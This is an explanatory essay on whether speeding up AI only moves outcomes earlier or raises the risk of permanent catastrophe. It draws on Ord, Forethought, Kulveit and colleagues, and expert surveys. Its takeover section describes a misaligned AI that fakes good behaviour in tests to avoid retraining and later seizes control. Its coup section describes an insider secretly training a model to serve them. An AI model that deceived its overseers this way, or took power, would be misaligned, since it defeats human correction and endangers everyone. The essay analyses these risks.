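# Does speeding up AI raise the chance of permanent catastrophe, or only bring the future forward?

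## What speeding up AI means, and what counts as a lasting effect

Companies and governments partly control the pace of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies decide how much computing power to buy and how much of it to use for building stronger models, and governments fund, license, tax and restrict that work. People who want AI sooner expect economic growth, better medicine and an advantage over rival countries. People who want it later fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, or some other irreversible loss. Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about whether changing the pace would change the long-term outcome or only its timing.

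Suppose a government shortens the permit process for power plants and data centres, and as a result developers build human-level AI (a system that can do nearly all the mental work a person can) in 2031 instead of 2032. In 2131, the world may simply look the way it would otherwise have looked in 2132. Or that may be only the usual result, and in a few cases out of a hundred humanity has lost control of its future because safety researchers needed the year they lost. Speeding up AI could also lower the risk of catastrophe, if an extra year of AI-assisted medicine stopped a pandemic that would have killed everyone.

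### Faster than what?

Acceleration means any change that makes AI capabilities arrive earlier than they would have on a stated baseline, which is the course of events without the action being judged. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, calls this baseline the default trajectory. A government that drops a planned restriction on AI accelerates AI if the restriction would otherwise have taken effect, but not if parliament would have voted it down anyway. People who agree on every detail of the decision can therefore disagree about whether it sped up AI, because they assume different baselines. Ord likewise counts a society as slowing down, relative to the default, if it declines to pursue a development that would have sped up progress, even if everything continues at its old speed.

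The baseline also limits how much an action can achieve. If a rival laboratory would have found the same training method eight months later, the first laboratory brought AI progress forward by eight months at most, however important the method. Ord thinks farming was probably a similar case, since people in at least five parts of the world took it up independently. But the phonetic alphabet arose only once, so its inventors may have changed the rate of progress permanently. Scholars disagree about which of these cases the industrial revolution resembles.

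### Three ways to go faster

"A year earlier" can mean quite different courses of events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed it would take about 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. This period is the takeoff, and most of the worry about AI takeover concerns it. Suppose that on the baseline the takeoff would run from January 2031 to July 2032.

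An earlier start shifts the whole takeoff, which now runs from January 2030 to July 2031 and still lasts 18 months. A faster passage keeps the original starting date but shortens the takeoff, which then runs from January to July 2031. Either way, the most capable system arrives a year earlier than in the baseline. An earlier start takes away a year of preparation but leaves people the same time to test each new system, notice what goes wrong and correct it, whereas a faster passage keeps the preparation time and cuts the time to react to a third. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is mainly about this shorter reaction time. It argues that decisions about matters such as the rights of digital beings would fall due faster than human institutions can deliberate, with no room for slow trial and error.

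A permanently higher rate is different again. Every later stage goes by more quickly as well, so the lead over the baseline keeps growing.

Ord uses a graph to distinguish a fixed lead from a growing one. The horizontal axis is time, and the vertical axis is how well humanity is doing at each moment, which he calls its instantaneous value. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. An *advancement* shifts the rest of the curve to the left by a fixed amount, so the default curve v(t) becomes v(t + δ), where δ is the size of the lead. A *speed-up* compresses the curve horizontally towards the present, which gives v(γt), with γ a little above 1. If γ is 1.01, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, which is the same lead a one-year advancement gives. After 1,000 years, the lead from the speed-up has grown to ten years, while the lead from the advancement is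 still one year.

Ord does not rule out lasting speed-ups, but he doubts that we can cause many of them, because if a change would permanently raise the rate of progress, somebody would usually have made it sooner or later. In that case, making the change today only brings it forward, which is an advancement. Most talk of accelerating AI probably describes advancements too, even when people mean a lasting speed-up.

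His two terms do not separate an earlier start to the takeoff from a faster passage through it, since a compressed takeoff also leaves the world a fixed amount ahead once it is over. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner come closer in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which defines a temporary acceleration as faster growth across a particular range of technology levels, and a permanent one as faster growth from some level onwards. Even an earlier start involves faster progress across some range, because nobody can skip a year. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) describes it as a short burst after which the world stays a year ahead. Such a burst leads to an earlier start if it comes before the takeoff, and to a faster passage if it comes during it.

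Ord's advancement moves everything forward together, including science, the economy, laws and moral norms. The permit policy moves AI forward, while courts, treaties and safety research may not speed up, or may catch up only in part. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their simplest result, that faster progress never raises the long-run risk, holds only when everything that affects risk accelerates in perfect balance, and implies nothing about pulling some technologies forward without the rest. A push on AI alone is unbalanced, at least at first.

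### Two meanings of "temporary"

People who say that speeding up AI has a temporary effect may be making either of two claims, and the evidence for one gives little support to the other.

They may mean that the speedup is temporary. Developers might gain six months from the new permits, then run short of chips or good ideas, so that by 2035 AI is where it would have been anyway. Or they may mean that the speedup is permanent but doesn't change the character of the long-term future. Human-level AI, and everything after it, would then arrive a year early.

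A temporary push can have a permanent effect. Suppose the six-month lead has vanished by 2035, but in 2032, while it lasted, developers deployed a system that nobody yet knew how to control, and it seized power. Returning to the old timetable would not undo that. In slides for a talk on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this sort of gain a temporary level effect, with growth faster now and slower later, and they find its effect on long-run risk ambiguous. For a while, the world has a different level of technology than it would have had, and that level may be more or less dangerous.

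The claim that only the date changes is weakest for outcomes that the world cannot recover from. Suppose that the earlier arrival of AI raises the chance of some bad outcome by one percentage point. If the outcome is a collapse of the banking system, and the world has an even chance of recovering in each decade, then the difference shrinks to half a point after ten years, an eighth of a point after thirty, and about a thousandth of a point after a century. If recovery is impossible, as with human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, the full percentage point remains no matter how much time passes.

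Ord gives three reasons why actions that affect the risk of a permanent catastrophe can have lasting effects, when most actions do not. Such a catastrophe could happen in our own time, it would rule out any later recovery, and people could prevent it by acting together. An action today can therefore affect an event only a few years away and still have a value that scales with everything that might happen if the catastrophe is avoided.

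The extra percentage point of risk has a lasting effect only if a world that escapes catastrophe has some chance of never suffering one later. If a later catastrophe were certain, as it is in one branch of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the extra point would change only when catastrophe happens.

### Four terms for risk

The *hazard rate* is the chance that catastrophe strikes in a given period, if it has not already struck. For an old car, it is the chance that the engine fails this month, given that it has run until now. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through a figure that recurs in proposals to regulate AI, a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, this adds up to 0.12 and gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is slightly below 12 percent because catastrophe can strike in a later month only if it has not struck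 in an earlier one.

*Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all time, and it determines the chance that catastrophe ever happens. Someone who cycles to work in heavy traffic runs a tiny risk each morning, but their chance of ever having a bad crash depends on the sum over all the mornings. The hazard rate and cumulative risk can move in opposite directions. Faster progress could make this decade more dangerous, and people living through it would notice only that rise, but the total may still fall if faster progress also brings forward an age in which the hazard is close to zero.

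*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives asteroids as the standard example. Each extra year is another year in which one could hit, so an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. This kind of risk is a reason to move past the current level of technology quickly.

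*Transition risk*, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from making the change itself. Where the risk is purely of this kind, delay in itself is neither good nor bad. For example, a patient doesn't make going under general anaesthetic any safer merely by waiting another month. The risk can fall if the anaesthetist spends that month learning to do the job better, and people who want more time for safety research want to use a delay in this way.

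Sources disagree about which kind of risk AI poses. The EA Forum entry treats it as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan counts both kinds. Training a stronger model carries step risk because nobody yet knows its properties, and leaving a model in use carries state risk because each month gives it a fresh chance to act against its developers' intentions. On his account, slowing down by spreading the same progress over more months adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, before counting any benefit from extra safety research. A full pause stops the step risk while it lasts, but the models already in use continue to add state risk.

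### Who wants what

Technology optimists think that going too slowly is the greater danger. In *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, James Pethokoukis opposes a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause all data-centre construction. He predicts that if such efforts succeed, America will stagnate and an authoritarian China will dominate the world. Effective accelerationists, a loose online movement, go further and treat faster technological progress as a goal in its own right.

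A group of economists reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner argues that stagnation is the risky course and that growth leads to safety, because richer societies will spend more on protection and progress brings protective technologies. In the latest version of their joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are slightly more guarded. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", so some rates could still be too high. Economists do not all agree with them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that faster growth raises the hazard of extinction in a model where transformative AI runs the world and nobody works to reduce the danger.

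Others want a managed pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions trying to deal with AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Gan reports that Amodei also argues that slower capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the existential risk each company may create, for example to 1 percent a month.

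Others want a halt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop construction of AI data centres. A pause need not be permanent, and its supporters disagree about what should end it.

Hardly anyone in these camps thinks speed is good or bad in every respect. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing as an accelerationist because "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration*, describes work by the economist Chad Jones that conflicts with his own view. According to that work, people who care a good deal about risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI for economic gain alone, though less so if AI could lengthen human lives. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,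 Bostrom finds fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable because he thinks the risk of waiting is low compared with the risk of the step to advanced AI. But he grants that speed looks better if we count only people alive now, some of whom advanced technology might save from dying.

Much of the disagreement is about which technologies to speed up. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the strongest reason to bring superintelligent AI forward is that it might help manage the risks from other dangerous inventions, provided that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. But an earlier date leaves less time to work out how to align it. One way to avoid this problem is differential development, Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. This changes the order in which technologies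 arrive without requiring AI to come sooner.

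## Which bad outcomes could be permanent

Human extinction is the simplest permanent outcome, because nobody would be left to undo it. But in many accounts of how AI could ruin the long-term future, people survive, so the outcome is permanent only if they and their descendants never recover. The reason they would never recover differs among an AI takeover, a slow loss of human influence, a coup by a few people, and lock-in, in which values, rulers or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

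### A sudden takeover by AI

In the usual story, a company trains an AI system far more capable than any person. Training leaves the system with aims its developers did not intend, but it behaves well in their tests because it can work out that they would otherwise retrain it. The company sells access, and soon millions of copies are writing software, managing factories and advising generals. Once the copies could win a conflict with humanity, they start one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names this as one of two scenarios behind most work on existential risk from AI, the other being deliberate misuse by people.

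If the AI systems kill everyone, the loss is permanent. If they only take control, people would have to win it back from systems that run the weapons, read most messages and can restore themselves from backups.

The best chance of reversing a takeover would probably come early. AI systems that had seized a company's data centres would still need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, and those people could stop work. Stopping work would no longer be effective once robots could build and repair the machines that AI runs on. In its paper on the intelligence explosion, Forethought expects advanced AI to lead to an economy in which factories build more factories without human labour. But it also expects the change to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

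Both when takeoff starts and how fast it goes seem to matter here. An earlier start leaves less time for alignment research, and a faster takeoff gives developers less chance to catch a weaker system attempting something similar and learn from its failure.

### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Markets, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today, and the paper argues that this is largely because they cannot function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns one too.

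Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work. A firm that insists on human approval for each investment loses business to one that lets AI decide. Other firms follow, and less of the economy's income goes to workers. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them even less able to compete. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a decade of rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

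Governments would also need their citizens less. They depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to a "rentier state", a country that gets its revenue from oil or a similar source and so has less need to listen to its taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and using AI to police its streets would have little to fear from a strike or a protest.

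The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so those that ruined their followers' communities tended to die out with them. AI systems could spread such ideas without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually train their products not to imitate it. The example therefore shows that such a pattern can spread through AI models, but it is little evidence that people cannot stop it.

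People could lose influence and still live well. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they grow richer through shares or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people cannot pay for what they need to survive. It presents gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

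The loss could become irreversible because people would lose the means to resist before most of them wanted to. For example, voters could demand a basic income to replace their lost wages. But their income would then depend on political decisions, and because the state would no longer need their taxes, a later government could cut the payments with little harm to itself.

People could still reverse the process while their votes, labour and taxes still matter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of GDP goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, so that people can see the decline in time. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They argue that aligning each AI system with its owner's instructions would not be enough, because every firm could get what it asked for while competition pushed the whole economy away from what people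 want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. This assumption is doubtful because tens of millions of people who had just lost their jobs would still have votes, and many would use them against AI companies. Their backlash might come too late or achieve too little, but anyone who argues that this loss of power would be permanent has to explain why the backlash would fail.

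The speed of the transition probably matters more here than when it starts. Laws, unions and social habits adapt over years, so people have far more chance to respond to a change that takes two decades than to one that takes two years. Starting the same transition a year earlier, without shortening it, would make much less difference. But slowing it down would not remove the cause, because firms would still have a reason to replace people with cheaper machines.

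### A small group seizing power

A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and enough ordinary people to keep the country running. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of all those people.

They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could commission military AI systems that obey no one else, then use them to stay in office after losing an election. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and it would keep doing so in every army and ministry that later bought it. Or a company's leaders could keep the strongest system to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons and outmanoeuvre a government that has nothing comparable.

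Dictatorships have ended before, often because the dictator died. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. Nobody would have been left to succeed him or plot against him, and without interference from abroad the regime might have lasted indefinitely. A real dictator with such tools might still give up power or adopt better values, but Forethought thinks dictators would be less likely than other people to reconsider their values, since nobody could force them to answer an opposing argument. It also suspects that people who seize power over the whole world are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

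A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would not rule out an AI takeover. Plotters have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and they can't easily have other people monitor those systems during the coup. A misaligned AI could therefore turn the coup to its own ends. If the commenter is right, a higher risk of human coups also raises the risk of AI takeover.

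Faster AI progress makes a coup easier because the same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability. Suppose one company is six months ahead of everyone else. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every two years, the company's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals'. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. The date also matters because it affects which companies and governments could attempt a coup.

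### Lock-in of values and institutions

Lock-in can follow a takeover or a coup, but it could also result from a well-meaning world government, an international treaty, or parents choosing their children's values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if, before then, it could easily have turned out in many ways in the long run, but afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. On this definition, a locked-in society can still change a great deal. For example, if either the United States or China could come to dominate the world, the victory of one might lock in something important even if its system of government later changed radically.

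Forethought summarises the paper's main example, in which a dominant power wants a constitution to last forever. The power trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and designs all military and police robots to obey that system. It stores copies of the system in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the original goal. This would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court had to interpret the American constitution.

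People could also lock in values without any enforcement. They might edit their own minds so they could never doubt their religion or party, or give the next generation of digital beings a permanent love of the existing order. Settling space could have a similar effect if each star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever claimed a star first might then keep it for good, and a decision about property rights made in a few years could determine who owns most of the galaxy.

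A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. Forethought describes a government that can expect to hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in every period. It has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually if the process continues. But if the chance of losing power halves with each period, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. Both governments would look very secure for the first few centuries, so a long period of stability is weak evidence of permanence.

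A lock-in might be reversible if the people who wrote the rules allowed for revision, or if some territory stayed outside the system. Its danger depends on when it happens, because the values that become fixed are probably those of the people in power at the time. One in 1800 might well have preserved slavery. Waiting helps if moral views are improving and hurts if they are getting worse. Speed also matters, because a fast takeoff leaves little time to deliberate. Forethought calculates that if the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

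### The argument that such outcomes would last

Most claims that an outcome other than extinction could be permanent rely on some version of this argument. An AI system can keep the same goals indefinitely, whereas human rulers die and their heirs disagree with them. A power with such systems can suppress its rivals, and then nothing outside its control is left to overturn it. People have disputed each of these premises.

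Computers could keep an AI's goals stable over millions of years by storing several copies, comparing them and repairing any that differ from the rest. Without repair, even rare errors would add up over that time. If each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about three in a million. With more copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is even smaller.

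Value drift is a harder problem. A system's goals may change as it learns from experience, but a system that never learns will have to apply its old rules to situations nobody foresaw. Reloading the original helps only if the original gives sensible answers about a world it has never seen. Reloading also can't correct a mistake in the original goals, since every copy would contain it. A ruler who wants to lock in a constitution would therefore first have to solve the alignment problem.

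A misaligned AI that had seized power would also have difficulty preserving its goals in the successors it built, and those goals might drift a long way over time. Human disempowerment could still be permanent, as long as no change in goals led the AI systems in charge to return power to people. Whether goals can be kept stable therefore matters much more to whether particular values get locked in than to whether an AI takeover would be permanent.

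The claim that one power can suppress its rivals looks weaker, because several companies and countries are building advanced AI and may remain roughly equal. Forethought thinks a single country or alliance will probably pull far ahead during an intelligence explosion, because even a small lead could grow into a decisive one. If nobody does, Forethought suggests that a balance among several powers could also become permanent, as long as defending territory remains much easier than attacking it. History gives this idea little support, since castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought answers that one day there may be nothing left to invent, and the balance between attack and defence would then stop shifting.

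Competition among many AI systems would make it harder for any one of them to settle the future permanently, but it might not help people much. In the gradual scenario, competition drives people out of their jobs and positions of authority. A world of a thousand rival AI systems could be turbulent and unpredictable, and humans could still have no say in it.

Outside forces such as plagues, droughts, foreign armies and new inventions have brought down past regimes. Advanced technology could prevent or predict most natural disasters, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and a civilisation that had already invented everything would face no surprises from new technology. Each of these steps assumes a lot, and nobody knows how far away the end of invention is, or whether it exists. The rulers could also change their minds. Forethought accepts this, but argues that they probably would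 not want to.

Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the evidence. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, relying on the idea that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. He had no in-depth technical report to support that idea, and in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

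The case for permanence is strongest for an AI takeover in which machines no longer need human workers, because that outcome can last even if the AIs' goals change and no single power dominates. The case is weaker for a human dictatorship or a particular constitution, which has to survive every rival and every later change of mind. But a dictatorship that lasted ten thousand years would matter enormously to everyone who lived under it, even if it wasn't permanent.

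### Permanent regimes that ended, and losses that lasted

Many rulers have believed that their order would last. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, which fell after twelve years. The Khmer Rouge purged Cambodia of religion and opposition in the 1970s and lost power within four years. Mary I restored Catholicism in England and had Protestants burned at the stake, but her half-sister Elizabeth made the country Protestant again soon after Mary's death. Poland's neighbours finished dividing it among themselves in 1795, and it became a state again in 1918.

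None of these regimes proved permanent, but they ended for reasons that might not apply to a future one. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Mary died without children. Poland regained its independence after the empires that ruled it had collapsed. The hardliners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because members of the security forces would not storm the Russian parliament. A world government with an undying ruler and an army of robots would be safe from all of these. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces around unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Past upheaval shows that history has not settled so far, but we can't infer from it whether history ever will.

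Some losses have lasted. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. According to figures Forethought cites, it killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The last passenger pigeon died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914, a few decades after flocks had darkened the sky over North America. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Unlike Poland, which still had millions of Poles, these groups had no surviving members who could rebuild them.

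A disempowered humanity might fall somewhere in between, because people would survive but be unable to recover their position. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists are producing remarkable work today, and modern technology has helped them share it more widely than before. But their nations have not regained control of the continent, and few people expect them to. They could in principle, but other people hold nearly all the land and power and don't intend to return most of it.

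### Would every takeover be bad?

A permanent outcome could also be good. Some people think AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity, with rich lives and achievements of their own. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity, not resist it. On this view, preferring a human future to an AI one may be a prejudice in favour of our own species.

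Forethought concedes that if AI systems disempowered or killed humanity, they would probably go on to build a civilisation. Someone who calls this a loss for the long-term future must therefore believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

Human extinction by other means might not leave our part of the universe permanently empty either. Suppose a pandemic killed every human but spared most other mammals. Forethought's essay puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50 percent, and the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe, if nobody on Earth did, at about 50 percent. If both chances are 50 percent, the chance that our region would stay empty is 25 percent. If the replacements were as good as us, preventing human extinction would then be worth about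 75 percent less to the long-term future than if nothing could replace us. This result depends heavily on one essay's guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away.

Opponents of AI succession reply that AI is unlikely to end up with good values by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that shares most human values but lacks our sense of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which we would consider almost worthless. AI systems might also have no experiences, in which case even an impressive AI civilisation would contain no happiness or suffering.

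How AI gained power would matter too. An AI system that deceived its developers and overpowered humanity would have put its own aims above the lives and wishes of billions of people, which is a bad sign for how it would treat anyone else. If people remain in control, they can still choose to create AI successors later, once they know which systems are conscious and what those systems value. A takeover would remove that choice. So a defender of AI succession has good reason to oppose an early takeover by whichever system is capable of one.

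Human rule isn't safe by default either. Forethought argues that futures under human control also vary enormously in value, and that anyone willing to judge an AI civilisation worse than a human one should also be willing to judge some human futures worse than others. It therefore gives coups and lock-in a lot of weight alongside AI takeover.

### How likely experts think these outcomes are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered it. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at about 16 percent, because a minority gave very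 high figures.

Another group of respondents received almost the same question, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" given as the cause. Their median was 10 percent. This figure should be no higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such an outcome. Respondents probably had no precise probabilities in mind and found the danger easier to imagine when given a specific cause. The survey supports the claim that many AI researchers see a real chance of permanent disaster, but it isn't precise enough to show whether that chance is nearer 5 percent or 10.

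The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) debated their forecasts over several months. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so these figures exclude futures in which billions of people survive but are disempowered, which the 2023 survey included. They also exclude anything after 2100. Respondents to both the tournament and the survey answered before the much more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

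Neither exercise gives separate figures for a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of influence, and neither question covers a human dictatorship well. Forethought's essay is broader, but it gives only one author's judgement. He expects events this century to settle about a third of our uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-term future will be. He attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction or AI takeover, such as coups, constitutions and the division of outer space.

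## Whether a push on the pace of AI lasts or fades

A company that releases a product six months early can affect the chance of an AI takeover only if part of that lead remains when AI systems become capable of taking over. Most of the lead may be gone by then, because rivals catch up, chips run short, and investors who spent their money early have less to spend later. But AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which could help an early lead last.

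### How much of a head start survives

Suppose a company releases an AI product 26 weeks earlier than it otherwise would have. Investors notice and put more money into AI. Developers use the money to buy chips and hire researchers, so they train stronger models sooner. Eventually one of them builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The *pass-through* is the fraction of the 26-week speedup that carries over to the arrival of transformative AI. If it is 20 percent, transformative AI arrives about five weeks early.

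A few ordinary setbacks could together make the pass-through that low. Perhaps a rival would have released a similar product halfway through the 26 weeks, so investors saw something new only 13 weeks sooner. Perhaps developers can use only 60 percent of the extra money, because chip factories are at full capacity and new data centres are waiting for electricity. That would leave about eight weeks. And perhaps some investors had planned to spend the same money a year later and now won't, which cuts the remaining gain by a third, to about five weeks.

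These fractions are invented, but the obstacles are familiar. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

How much of a push lasts also depends on what kind of push it is. When chip factories are full, a company with an extra billion dollars mostly buys chips that another company would have bought, so the world ends up with about the same number of chips. The purchase may still speed up AI if the buyer uses all the chips for one larger training run. Factory capacity doesn't limit the spread of a published method, and other developers can copy it within days, but some of them may have been about to find it themselves. An early product speeds up AI mainly because other people see it and conclude that there is money to be made.

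Spending money earlier is more likely to bring takeoff forward if takeoff is already close. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* compares two cases. In the first, takeoff is so far away that developers will be spending as much as they can afford by the time it begins, whatever they do now. Slower growth in spending later then offsets the extra spending today, and if the extra spending doesn't also speed up chip design or software, takeoff begins on the same date. The only lasting benefit is that researchers get more time to study stronger models. In the second case, takeoff begins before spending reaches its limit. It comes sooner because the later slowdown has no time to cancel the early push.

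### How much did Anthropic's founding speed up the field?

In 2023, two people who worried about AI risk argued online about Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI. One of them, a critic of the company, guessed that it had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. Google had not yet released anything comparable, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited. The critic thought the effect on the final date would be even larger, since early products attract money and talent, and better AI helps people build the next AI.

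The other replied that releasing a product earlier is very different from reaching transformative AI earlier. OpenAI and its main competitors already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and their research would have continued even if the public had never seen ChatGPT.

Much of their disagreement was about why people invest in AI. If a first impressive product starts a rush of investment that takes time to build, releasing it early also brings forward everything that follows. If investment instead depends on how good the best current model is, holding back ChatGPT would hardly have mattered as long as GPT-4 still came out on the same day. Anthropic's defender guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. An early release also gets politicians' attention sooner, which may bring forward regulation that slows AI down.

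The defender also doubted that a three-month lead could grow. Nearly all the product releases that excite investors would have happened before transformative AI anyway, the defender argued, so moving them all forward by three months should bring transformative AI forward by only three months. This seems right for a single early release. But founding a company adds a competitor that may keep putting pressure on the others for years, and the critic argued that each new feature from one company forces the rest to respond. Neither side had data that could settle the matter, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without Anthropic.

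They came closer to agreeing that the effect changes over time. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, the defender had been much more worried than afterwards that a careful new company would speed up the field, because one more competitor adds less speed once everyone is already racing.

### Is the course already fixed?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes much further than the claim that others would have done the same work anyway. The three wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because economic incentives and physical limits determine where technology goes. On this view, people can at most delay it.

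Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the modern way to smelt aluminium without knowing of the other's work. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. British and German engineers first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

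If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone at about the same time. Cases like this are good evidence that one inventor, or one AI company, has little effect on when a technology arrives. They are weaker evidence about what happens when everyone slows down together, because a law against telephones would have stopped both Bell and Gray, who lived in the same country.

Barnett and colleagues also allow for more change in timing than their title suggests. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, and they want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring cures and wealth sooner. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained it. That gap is longer than the 18 months a takeoff might last. The eventual invention of advanced AI also doesn't determine whether people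 will know how to control it when it arrives. So even if the invention is inevitable, its timing could greatly affect the chance of a permanent loss.

Attempts to restrain technologies have had mixed results. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and America. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. However, American regulation nearly ended the growth of nuclear power, and nobody is known to have cloned a human. Barnett and colleagues reply that coal and gas could replace nuclear power, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.

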